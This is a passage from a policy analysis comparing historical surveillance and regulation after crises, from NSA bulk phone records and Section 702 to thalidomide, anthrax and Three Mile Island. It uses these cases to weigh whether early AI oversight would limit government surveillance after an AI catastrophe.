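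The United States already had a legal framework for surveillance, and Congress extended it within seven weeks of the attacks, but the president still bypassed it. This weakens the case that an existing framework will contain a crisis response. The old law still had some effect. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials refused to certify part of the program as lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush changed the program. The government then began asking the FISA court to approve the programs. The court allowed bulk collection of internet records in 2004 and of telephone records in May 2006.

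Congress dealt with the collection of messages through a temporary law in 2007 and then Section 702 of FISA in 2008. The 2008 law put the collection under yearly court review. It also legalized much of what the president had been doing on his own authority and gave the companies that had helped him protection from lawsuits.

### Everyone's telephone records

Starting in 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered certain telephone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records, and it renewed the order about every ninety days. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

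An analyst could search the database only from a starting number, or "seed". One of 22 designated officials first had to decide that there was reasonable suspicion, based on facts the official could state, that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number within three "hops", as the NSA called them, which meant the numbers in contact with the seed, the numbers in contact with those, and one further layer.

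Three hops reach a very large number of people. Suppose, as an invented example, that each phone number is in contact with 50 others and no two contact lists overlap. The first hop then returns 50 phone numbers, the second 2,500 and the third 125,000. A two-hop search from one suspect would return 2,550 phone numbers in total, and a three-hop search would return more than 127,000, nearly all belonging to people who had never communicated with the suspect.

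The program remained secret until June 2013, when the Guardian published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined it, with access to classified files. In January 2014 the Board reported that it could not find "a single instance" in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. The program mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found without it.

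The Board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Four parts of the law's wording stood in the way:

- The records had no link to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Nobody could call the records of a whole country "relevant" to an investigation without emptying the word of meaning.
- The law covered records that a company already had, and the orders made companies supply new ones every day.
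- The law let the FBI obtain records, and the NSA was collecting them.

Two of the five members disagreed with parts of this analysis and with the recommendation to end the program. The Board found no deliberate abuse, and it traced the NSA's violations of the court's rules to the program's size and technical complexity. It emphasized the danger of future misuse, such as blackmail or intimidation by officials who held everybody's calling history.

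The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended a body like the Board in 2004. Congress made the Board an independent agency in 2007, but its chairman took office only in May 2013, five days before the first stories from Snowden's documents were published. For nearly all the time the program ran, the only body charged with weighing counterterrorism against privacy either did not exist or was incomplete.

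### What the sunset clauses achieved

In 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen temporary PATRIOT Act provisions permanent. Section 215, roving wiretaps and the lone-wolf provision remained temporary, and Congress extended them at least six times between 2005 and 2011, sometimes by only a few months. Congress voted for two of these extensions without changing Section 215 while the NSA was using that section to collect the whole country's call records. Most members could hardly have judged the program from the text of the law, which gave no sign that it existed. Medine said the government should have told the public in 2006 that it meant to use Section 215 this way.

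After the public learned of the program, the expiration deadline helped bring about reform. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the program exceeded what Section 215 authorized, and the three provisions expired on June 1 while senators were still debating. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed the provisions but ended bulk collection. Telephone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could request only those within two hops of a specific suspect number. The act also let the FISA court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. Former judges of the court had told the Board that this would help them.

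The narrower program still collected over 151 million call and text records in 2016 and over 534 million in 2017, according to a Cato Institute witness who told Congress that the increase was the opposite of what the reform intended. Even the 2017 figure was small compared with the earlier collection of nearly all call records. The NSA had trouble keeping the data within legal limits, deleted years of records in 2018 and stopped using the program soon afterwards.

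The three provisions expired again on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewals but never agreed on one. Congress thus let powers from 2001 and 2004 lapse, although Liu points out that investigators could still use them in cases that began before they expired.

The bulk collection of telephone records lasted about fourteen years, roughly the last nine under Section 215. A deadline alone did little to shorten it. The reform needed a leak, a critical report from people with access to the files, and a court ruling, which the deadline then forced Congress to act on. A sunset clause on an emergency program to monitor AI users would probably be much more effective if officials also had to publish what they collected and what the program had achieved before each vote.

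### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 is much larger than what remained of Section 215. The agencies had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI can search the collection without a warrant for messages to or from a particular American.

In 2024, Congress added limits to the law but also expanded its reach. It wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches into the statute. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than fifty reforms (Himes). The FBI reported that its searches for Americans' data fell 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that the true figure might be much higher, because the FBI had failed to track all its searches (Goitein (2026)). She also objected that the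 2024 changes let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of American organizations.

On June 12, 2026, Section 702 expired for the first time, after a renewal failed in the House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Two causes were the long dispute over warrants and President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for the law collapsed after that choice (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), because lawmakers who had trusted earlier officials with the power did not trust Pulte.

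The collection itself continued, because the FISA court had approved it for another year in March 2026 and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they expire, which for this one is March 17, 2027. After that, agencies collecting inside the United States will generally need a separate order for each target under the 1978 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). They could hardly obtain hundreds of thousands of these orders.

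Six days before the expiry, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the secretary of state to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence. They wrote that, if necessary, officials should draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A president who followed that advice would be using his own authority to continue collection that Congress had allowed to lapse, much as Bush relied on his own authority when he found the 1978 law too slow.

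Supporters want to restore the section before the new Congress meets in January. One plan was to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress must pass (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Negotiators had not settled the matter by mid-November. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the collection (McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure does not measure how often analysts would have lacked the information under a warrant rule for Americans.

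Privacy groups object that a renewal inside a defense bill would avoid a separate debate and vote. Any sunset clause has this weakness, because a legislature can meet the deadline with much less scrutiny by attaching the renewal to a bill it has to pass.

### A narrower response to Oklahoma City

On April 19, 1995, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The bomber was an American with antigovernment views. Congress responded a year later, in April 1996, with a law that authorized less surveillance than President Clinton had requested.

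Officials had proposals ready in this case too. The Clinton administration had sent Congress a terrorism bill two months before the Oklahoma City bombing, and Republicans had long wanted to limit prisoners' federal appeals. The 1996 law included those limits, made it a crime to give material support to any foreign group on an official list of terrorist organizations, and made it easier to deport foreign suspects. These measures had little to do with the bombing, since the bomber was an American who had used fertilizer. The proposal for wider wiretapping powers failed because conservatives who distrusted federal police joined civil libertarians in opposing it. Their alliance resembled the one in Volokh's example, in which voters block a larger camera system.

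Officials also had little success in limiting encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Since 1993, the government had proposed that manufacturers build in a way for investigators to unlock messages. The FBI pressed for such access after the bombing, and a House committee approved a version in 1997, but Congress never passed one. The government loosened its limits on exporting encryption in January 2000. Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites encryption's later importance to online banking and commerce as a reason to be glad that the restrictions failed.

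After September 11, Senator Judd Gregg called for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages. Banks and software companies depended on strong encryption by then, and the proposal had organized commercial opponents. Gregg soon dropped it, and the PATRIOT Act did not include it, even though these were the weeks when new surveillance powers were easiest to pass. Congress did approve roving wiretaps, which no comparable industry opposed.

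### France, 2015 to 2021

On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. Within a week, parliament extended the emergency and made it easier to place people under house arrest.

France had already widened its surveillance powers in July 2015, through a law the government introduced after the January attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The law let the intelligence services use software to look for suspicious patterns in communications records, and it created a new oversight commission. The government nevertheless used the emergency law in November.

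Police carried out more than 4,000 searches during the emergency without a judge's prior approval. Officials also confined several hundred people to their homes, including climate activists during the United Nations summit in Paris that December. In February 2016 the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether laws are constitutional, barred police from copying data from computers during these searches. Parliament restored the power five months later but required a judge to approve any use of the data.

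On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end within two weeks. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency for another six months. It voted for six extensions in all, and the emergency lasted until November 2017.

France roughly followed the ratchet Higgs described. Its state of emergency ended only when a new law had put milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, but usually to a town or larger area, and they needed a judge's approval to search a home. They could also set up security zones around events and close places of worship that promoted terrorism. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021, along with the software surveillance introduced in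 2015.

House arrests and searches intrude on people differently from surveillance, so not every French emergency measure is a precedent for reading private messages after an AI catastrophe. The software that scans communications records is a much closer precedent, but parliament authorized it before the state of emergency began.

### Tracking phones during the pandemic

Before the pandemic, a 2002 law already allowed Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, to obtain telephone companies' records, including phone locations, for security purposes. In March 2020, when Israel had only a few hundred confirmed cases of COVID-19, the cabinet used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet use these records to trace everyone who had been near an infected person. The cabinet approved the regulations overnight, before a parliamentary committee had finished examining the plan.

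Israel's Supreme Court ruled in April that the tracking could continue only if parliament passed a law for it. Parliament did so that summer, with limits on time and use. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with ordinary contact tracers. The government brought it back for a few days that November when the Omicron variant appeared, then stopped. Courts and parliament narrowed the program within about a year, far sooner than in the American case. The public knew of the tracking from the first day, so people could challenge it in court at once.

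In March 2020 Singapore's government released TraceTogether, a phone app built for the pandemic that recorded which other users had been nearby. Officials said they would use the data only to trace infections. By January 2021 more than three quarters of residents had the app or a wearable version, and the government was making one or the other a condition of entry to many public places. A minister then told parliament that police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal-procedure law and had already done so in a murder case.

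This required no new surveillance law, because a general power to demand evidence already covered any existing data, whatever officials had promised about its purpose. In February 2021, after public anger, parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. As the pandemic eased, the government shut down the system and deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

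The same thing could happen to conversations that AI companies keep to investigate safety incidents. Police could demand them with an ordinary warrant, and a promise to use them only for safety would offer little protection unless the law barred other uses.

### Norway after July 2011

On July 22, 2011, a far-right extremist killed 77 people with a bomb in Oslo and a gun on the island of Utøya, where a political youth group was holding its summer camp. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg promised to respond with more democracy and openness. Norway did not declare an emergency, and it passed no equivalent of the PATRIOT Act in the following weeks.

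The government appointed an independent commission, which found a year later that the authorities could have prevented the Oslo bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted, such as closing the street outside the prime minister's office. The commission mainly faulted officials for failing to use the plans and information they had, and this finding weakened their case for watching the public more closely. It did recommend some stricter laws, including a ban on semiautomatic weapons.

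Norway still expanded its powers, though more slowly than France or the United States. In 2013 parliament made it a crime for one person acting alone to prepare a terrorist attack, where the earlier law had focused on groups. A 2016 law let police secretly read data on suspects' computers. A 2020 law let the foreign-intelligence service collect cross-border communications in bulk, with court approval. The government defended the later laws mainly by citing Islamist terrorism, organized crime and hostile states, so the 2011 attacks were at most a partial cause of them.

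Another surveillance law never took effect. In April 2011, three months before the attacks, parliament had voted to make telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. The attacks did not speed up the law's introduction, which was repeatedly delayed, and the government abandoned it after the European Union's highest court struck down the underlying directive in 2014. Norway is therefore an example of restraint during the crisis, but a much weaker one over the following decade.

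### What these responses suggest about an AI catastrophe

| Case | Time to the first major new measure | Prepared beforehand? | What the government later gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | About three weeks (secret program) | In part | Bulk telephone records in 2015; three FISA powers in 2020 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | One year | Largely | Limits on encryption exports, which predated the bombing |
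| France, November 2015 | The same night | Yes, in a law of 1955 | Searches without a judge; the strictest house arrests |
| Israel, 2020 | A few weeks after the first case | Yes, the Shin Bet had the records | The whole tracking program |
| Singapore, 2020 | About two months after the first case | No | The app and nearly all its data |
| Norway, 2011 | Almost two years | No | Nothing substantial |

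The second premise of the early-oversight argument is that governments would respond to an AI catastrophe with intrusive surveillance, and these cases make it plausible. Four of the six governments acted within about two months, and the American government collected information about nearly everyone's telephone calls even though it was looking for a small number of people.

Well-known cases in which surveillance grew after a crisis are poor evidence of how likely such a response is. Writers on surveillance usually study these cases and overlook crises after which little changed. The first bombing of the World Trade Center, in 1993, killed six people and injured about a thousand, but Congress passed nothing resembling the PATRIOT Act in response. Cross-country averages give a better estimate of how often a crisis leads to new surveillance powers.

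The kind of disaster also seems to matter. The two attacks by citizens on their own country, in Oklahoma City and Norway, led to the slowest responses and the least surveillance in the short term. Two cases cannot prove a pattern, and September 11 killed many more people. But foreign terrorists gave officials a reason to search for hidden networks, and American law protects foreigners less. If a foreign group used an AI model to kill thousands, the response would probably be harsher than if an American company's accident killed as many.

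Officials also tended to watch whatever they thought carried the danger. They collected call records to find terrorists' contacts and phone locations to find people who had been near someone infected. After an AI catastrophe, the equivalent would be collecting people's conversations with AI models and records of who rented computing power.

The cases provide less evidence about the third premise, that modest oversight of AI developers makes such surveillance less likely or less severe. The earlier rules in these countries governed intelligence agencies and police, whereas the AI bills would regulate the companies that make the dangerous product. Terrorism and pandemics involve no equivalent of those companies. The cases also cannot show how many disasters oversight prevents, because each begins with a disaster that happened.

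These cases test a narrower claim, that rules already in force will restrain a government in a crisis. The record is mixed. Bush bypassed the FISA court, and in Singapore an older police power overrode the government's promises. Israeli judges forced the government to ask parliament for a law authorizing its surveillance, and later limited when the surveillance could be used. French judges imposed a few safeguards, but the 1955 law made the emergency powers available within hours. Oversight restrained officials most when the public knew about the program and a court could stop it. Requiring AI developers to publish safety plans would neither reveal a secret government program to monitor their customers nor enable a court to stop it.

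Existing records had a more consistent effect. Israel could start quickly because telephone companies were already supplying the Shin Bet with data, and American companies already had the call records the NSA wanted. A customer-identification rule for AI would create similar records, unlike a disclosure rule.

A closer test of the third premise would compare disasters involving technologies that governments already regulated with disasters involving unregulated ones.

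## Technologies regulated before a disaster

Gene splicing, dangerous pathogens, medicines and nuclear power already had safety rules in the United States when an accident, an attack or a public scare put them in the news. These cases are the closest historical test of the third premise, that modest oversight makes harsh surveillance less likely or less severe. After each shock, the government could control firms and laboratories more strictly, put people under surveillance, or do both.

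### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes that let it resist antibiotics, make a toxin or cause cancer. In July 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Researchers everywhere complied, according to Berg and Singer, two organizers of the conference that followed (*The recombinant DNA controversy*, 1995).

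About 150 scientists met at that conference in February 1975, at the Asilomar center in California, and agreed that work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The safest experiments needed only a simple laboratory, the most dangerous permitted ones needed airlocks and protective clothing, and a few were prohibited. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its federal funding. Private companies did not have to follow them, but most did, as Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

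Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, was in a hurry to set a federal standard. He recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists were losing patience with the voluntary agreement, and that critics in several towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research if no federal standard appeared soon. This was an argument for early oversight, though he wanted to prevent restrictions on science and was not thinking about surveillance.

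The NIH's rules for recombinant DNA research did not prevent harsher proposals. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium and asked a board of residents to study the danger. The following February it let the work resume under rules that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and at least one would have halted the research until the government had assessed the risk. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an eleven-member commission, mostly non-biologists, to set standards and license laboratories. In August 1977, Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported that scientific societies were lobbying hard against it. The bill stalled that autumn.

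House members then tried a milder bill, which would have applied the NIH's safety standards for recombinant DNA research to everyone for two years, with inspections and a $5,000 civil penalty. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the subcommittee handling the bill, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that Congress had never seriously considered any safety standards except the NIH guidelines. NIH director Donald Fredrickson endorsed the bill, but neither chamber voted on any of the twelve recombinant DNA bills. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978 that one obstacle was a dispute over whether federal law should override stricter local rules, which Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to protect.

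Berg and Singer credit the scientists' openness and caution with helping to avoid restrictive national legislation. Zimmerman's account gives this view some support, because it shows that legislators started from the existing guidelines. A member of Congress who worried about gene splicing could propose extending those rules instead of inventing new ones.

But the feared accident never happened. Berg and Singer themselves report that scientists had carried out millions of experiments by 1995 without any documented harm to public health. By 1977, specialists in infectious disease already thought it very unlikely that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the bacterium used in most of these experiments, could cause an epidemic. Legislators therefore had less and less reason to act, regardless of the guidelines. If the experiments were always harmless, the guidelines didn't prevent a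 disaster either.

Early caution may have created some of the demand for harsher rules. Time reported in 1977 that newspapers had largely ignored recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference and then printed frightening headlines. Kennedy held his first hearing two months after the conference. Fredrickson thought the scientists' decision to proceed with caution had led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation", but he also believed that scientists facing similar uncertainty should do the same.

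The guidelines are a much better test of whether early rules must grow. Within six months Fredrickson could see that they were too strict in places, but they had no procedure for revision, and the first revision took effect only in January 1979. It exempted many experiments and set out a procedure for further changes. The NIH loosened the rules twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

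Loosening the guidelines was easier because the NIH could change them without a vote in Congress and the scientists who advised it wanted to get on with their research. An AI law may be harder to loosen, since a legislature would have to amend it and the staff of the agency enforcing it may have little to gain from the change.

Meanwhile, some ninety communities around Boston had passed their own biotechnology rules by 2024, mostly because of commercial work, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Biotechnology companies came to value these rules because they made it easier to predict what a town would allow. In 1982, while Biogen was asking the city of Cambridge for permission to expand, one of its technicians poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink there. Biogen's president sampled water from nearby sewers and answered officials' questions.

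Even the strictest national bills targeted only researchers and the places where they worked. At most, the guidelines prevented licensing or a moratorium. Nobody in this dispute was close to imposing surveillance on the public, so the case cannot be used to show that early rules prevent it.

### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The supplier shipped the vials, but Harris had already called to complain about the delay, and his comments about his plans made the staff suspicious. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from owning plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud (Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*).

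This account comes from Stephen Morse, who helped lead the federal committee that designed the response. Congress adopted the committee's plan in the April 1996 antiterrorism law that followed the Oklahoma City bombing. From April 1997, any laboratory that sent or received a pathogen or toxin on a federal list had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), train its staff and follow safety procedures. The law also required the CDC to keep these materials available for legitimate research. Laboratories that already had a listed pathogen and did not transfer it did not have to register.

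That exemption mattered in the autumn of 2001, when somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that possessed anthrax, especially the strain used in the letters. The CDC could name only those that had transferred anthrax since 1997. Investigators saw this gap as a loophole that Congress should close.

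Congress closed this gap in two steps. The PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing listed pathogens. These included people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, people who had been committed to a mental institution, people in the country illegally and most visitors from states that the government said supported terrorism. A second law, signed in June 2002, required laboratories to register possession and use as well as transfers, and to give the government the names and fingerprints of everyone who needed access. The FBI would check each person, including for links to terrorism, violent groups or foreign powers. It told applicants that supplying their information was voluntary, but that they could be denied access if they withheld it.

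By the end of 2012 the program covered more than 400 facilities and over 13,000 people. It has no end date. It now extends to synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

Of the four cases, this one counts most against the argument for early oversight. Modest rules had been in force for more than four years but failed to prevent an attack. Within nine months of it, Congress ordered background checks on individual scientists, under rules that took effect in February 2003. The old rules also made the new ones easier to introduce. Laboratories on the 1997 register had already appointed a compliance official and met requirements on safety, training and records, so they mainly had to add security measures (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023). This fits well with Volokh's warning that a first rule can make the next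 one cheaper.

The most intrusive part of the 2001 law was its categories of restricted persons, which closely follow the federal list of people who may not own a gun. That list dates mostly from 1968. Congress did not take the categories from the 1996 rules, and it could have copied the gun list even if nobody had ever regulated laboratories.

The old rules may also have kept the new ones narrow. Congress needed to specify quickly which materials the law covered, and the CDC already had a list of the most dangerous ones, so the checks applied to people who handled those. Without a list, legislators might have covered far more of biology or left the choice to the FBI. This is plausible, but no document shows that Congress would have gone further.

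The rules could hardly have stopped the attack. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attack was a different danger from the one addressed by a rule about transfers between laboratories, which would have stopped somebody like Harris.

An AI disclosure law could leave a similar gap, with no record of who has copies of a freely downloadable model. If someone used such a model in an attack, officials might cite that gap as a reason to start tracking who has copies.

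#### What the checks cost science

Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues compared the number of papers published per million dollars of American funding before and after 2002, when the stricter pathogen rules became law. To allow for changes that affected all research, they also looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. CIDRAP (2010), an infectious disease news service, gives the results in the first two columns below. The last column is calculated from them.

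| Subject of the research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (covered by the rules) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola (covered) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Productivity fell for all three, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. They may not explain all of the difference either. Congress spent heavily on defenses against bioterrorism after the letters, and a field that suddenly gets much more money often publishes less per dollar for a while, as laboratories build facilities and hire staff. Casman's team also could not match individual grants to papers. The total number of anthrax and Ebola papers grew after 2002, as did the number of people writing them.

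The rules probably made this research more expensive without driving scientists out of it. Some scientists feared that the rules would slow work on vaccines and treatments and leave the public less safe. Morse also reports doubts about whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist, who could isolate many of the listed pathogens from nature.

### Medicines

American drug law is an example of an early rule preventing a disaster. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within sixty days, the company could go ahead. This was stricter than modest oversight, because the FDA could keep a product off the market. The law was also a response to an earlier disaster in 1937, when a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people.

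In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad were taking for morning sickness. Some twenty countries in Europe and Africa had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. More than 2,500 German babies had these defects, compared with 17 babies in the United States (WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026)).

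Thalidomide cases occurred in the United States because the 1938 drug law had a gap. Companies could give doctors an unapproved drug for testing with little supervision, and about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide this way, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

Kelsey's refusal became national news in July 1962. The FDA says the story gave new impetus to a stricter drug bill that Congress had been considering, and President Kennedy signed the bill on October 10. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline, and they had to keep records of harmful side effects and report them promptly.

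The early rule had kept thalidomide from being approved in the United States, yet a harsher law followed within three months. Legislators acted after a near miss at home and a disaster abroad, so preventing a catastrophe in one country may not prevent a strong reaction there. They also had a bill ready, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. If the FDA had approved thalidomide, the law might have been even harsher, but probably on drug companies.

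The 1962 law involved little surveillance of individuals. Reports of side effects contain medical details that could be sensitive, but the FDA seldom needs to know who a patient is to learn what the drug did. Its current reporting form requires companies to identify patients by initials or a code instead of by name. This is a working precedent for AI incident reports that omit the user's identity.

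### Nuclear power

Nuclear power never had a lightly regulated period in the United States. The government held a monopoly on the technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies build reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission. A company needed a permit to build a plant and a license to run it. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, which conflicted with its duty to regulate it, so Congress gave safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975.

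On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Around 144,000 people left the area over five days. The building contained nearly all the radiation. People nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

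Licensing had not prevented the accident, partly because nobody had properly studied information about similar earlier malfunctions at other plants or passed it on. The NRC's historians Walker and Wellock (2010) acknowledge this failure in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. The NRC afterwards created an office to review such events. California's Office of Emergency Services and its counterparts will need staff who can do the same for AI, or their reports will prevent very little.

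After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped granting operating licenses for almost a year and tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency plans. Plants had to notify it immediately of significant events. The NRC had already begun placing inspectors at plants under a program first authorized in 1977, and after the accident it assigned at least two to each plant. The industry set up its own body to inspect plants, partly to head off harsher government action, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. The magazine cites a 1995 economic study that found nuclear plants much less profitable under the stricter regulation.

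The response to the Three Mile Island accident was expensive but focused on its cause. Operators had misunderstood their instruments, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed their training and the control rooms, mostly using powers it already had. In August 1980 it issued its first full operating license since the accident, and it granted more than forty others over the next nine years. The crisis was managed by officials who understood the technology and had authority over the plants, and advocates of early AI oversight hope for much the same after an AI disaster.

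Workers did come under more scrutiny. Plants introduced programs to detect drug and alcohol abuse, and the NRC made testing mandatory in 1989. In 1986 Congress also required fingerprints and FBI checks for people with unescorted access to a nuclear plant, but it did so in an antiterrorism law, out of fear of sabotage rather than in response to the accident. The accident led to closer supervision of machines, companies and operators' skills.

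### Firms and people

| Technology | Rules before the shock | The shock | New control of firms or laboratories | New information about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary halt in 1974; NIH guidelines from 1976 | Public alarm, with no accident | Local rules; national bills failed and the NIH relaxed its guidelines | Little or none |
| Dangerous pathogens | Registration of laboratories that transferred listed agents, from 1997 | Anthrax letters of 2001: five deaths | Registration of possession and use; inspections; security rules | Names, fingerprints and FBI checks for everyone with access |
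| Medicines | Safety review before sale, from 1938 | Thalidomide in 1962: thousands of cases abroad, 17 in the United States | Proof that drugs work; explicit approval; reports of side effects | Medical details, usually without names |
| Nuclear power | Licensing from 1954; a separate regulator from 1975 | Three Mile Island in 1979: no detectable harm to health | Better equipment and training; more inspectors; emergency plans | Drug and alcohol tests for workers |

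In three of the four cases, governments regulated firms more strictly after the shock, though for recombinant DNA only local governments did so. Early rules therefore do not reliably prevent heavier regulation later. Anthropic warned in 2024 that delay would lead to badly designed AI rules. That may be right, but early regulation did not protect drug companies or nuclear plants from stricter rules later.

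Background checks followed only deliberate misuse or the fear of it. Thalidomide harmed far more people than the anthrax letters did, yet Congress responded to it by regulating drug companies. After the letters, officials were looking for a culprit and worried about another attacker. Whether somebody intended a disaster seems to affect surveillance more than its severity does. These precedents suggest that if an AI model caused a catastrophe by accident, the government would mostly focus on its developer. The danger to privacy would be much greater if a person had used the model as a weapon.

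Even the pathogen checks covered only thousands of people who had chosen to work with dangerous materials, while the NSA telephone program that began in the same months collected the call records of nearly everyone. AI models are closer to telephones, since more than a billion people use them. A check on everyone with access could stay small only if it were limited to the most dangerous models.

### What would have happened without the early rules

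Thalidomide allows the best comparison because other countries lacked America's rules. When the drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957, no national law there required a company to prove that a medicine was safe. The difference in the number of injured children between the two countries is strong evidence that early oversight can prevent a disaster. Kelsey's persistence also mattered, since another reviewer might have let the sixty-day review period run out.

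West Germany's response is harder to reconcile with the early-oversight argument. The country suffered the full thalidomide disaster without strong rules in place, yet it did not respond with surveillance of the public. Its parliament eventually required companies to obtain approval for new medicines, under a law that took effect in 1978. Early rules in the United States protected thousands of children but probably made no difference to privacy, because privacy was not at risk.

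Without the earlier rules, pathogen regulation would probably have turned out fairly similar. Congress would still have faced an unsolved attack in the weeks after September 11, and it could still have copied the gun law's list of prohibited people. With no register to build on, the government might have started the checks later and run them more chaotically. It is unclear whether the checks would also have been broader.

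The United States offers no comparison between licensed and unlicensed private nuclear reactors, since none ever ran there without a license. A good regulator does not necessarily keep the public calm. Sweden, for example, had its own nuclear regulator and suffered no accident, yet it held a referendum after Three Mile Island. Its parliament then resolved to close every reactor by 2010, a deadline it later abandoned.

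Nobody can know how the recombinant DNA debate would have gone without Asilomar. Scientists might have worked quietly until there was evidence that the research was safe, and Congress might never have taken an interest. Or the first alarming rumor might have led Cambridge and other cities to ban the work. Fredrickson, who dealt with the threats at the time, thought bans were a real possibility. His judgment deserves some weight, but he was also defending his own decision.

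None of the four cases shows modest oversight preventing surveillance. They don't rule it out either, because none combines modest rules with the kind of catastrophe the argument is about. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the 1996 pathogen rules were about as mild as today's AI disclosure laws, but no accident followed the guidelines, and the anthrax letters that followed the pathogen rules killed five people, too few to count as that kind of catastrophe. The drug and nuclear rules were forms of licensing, so their successes are better evidence for the MONITOR Act than for California's SB 53.

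## Statistics on emergencies, rights and democracy

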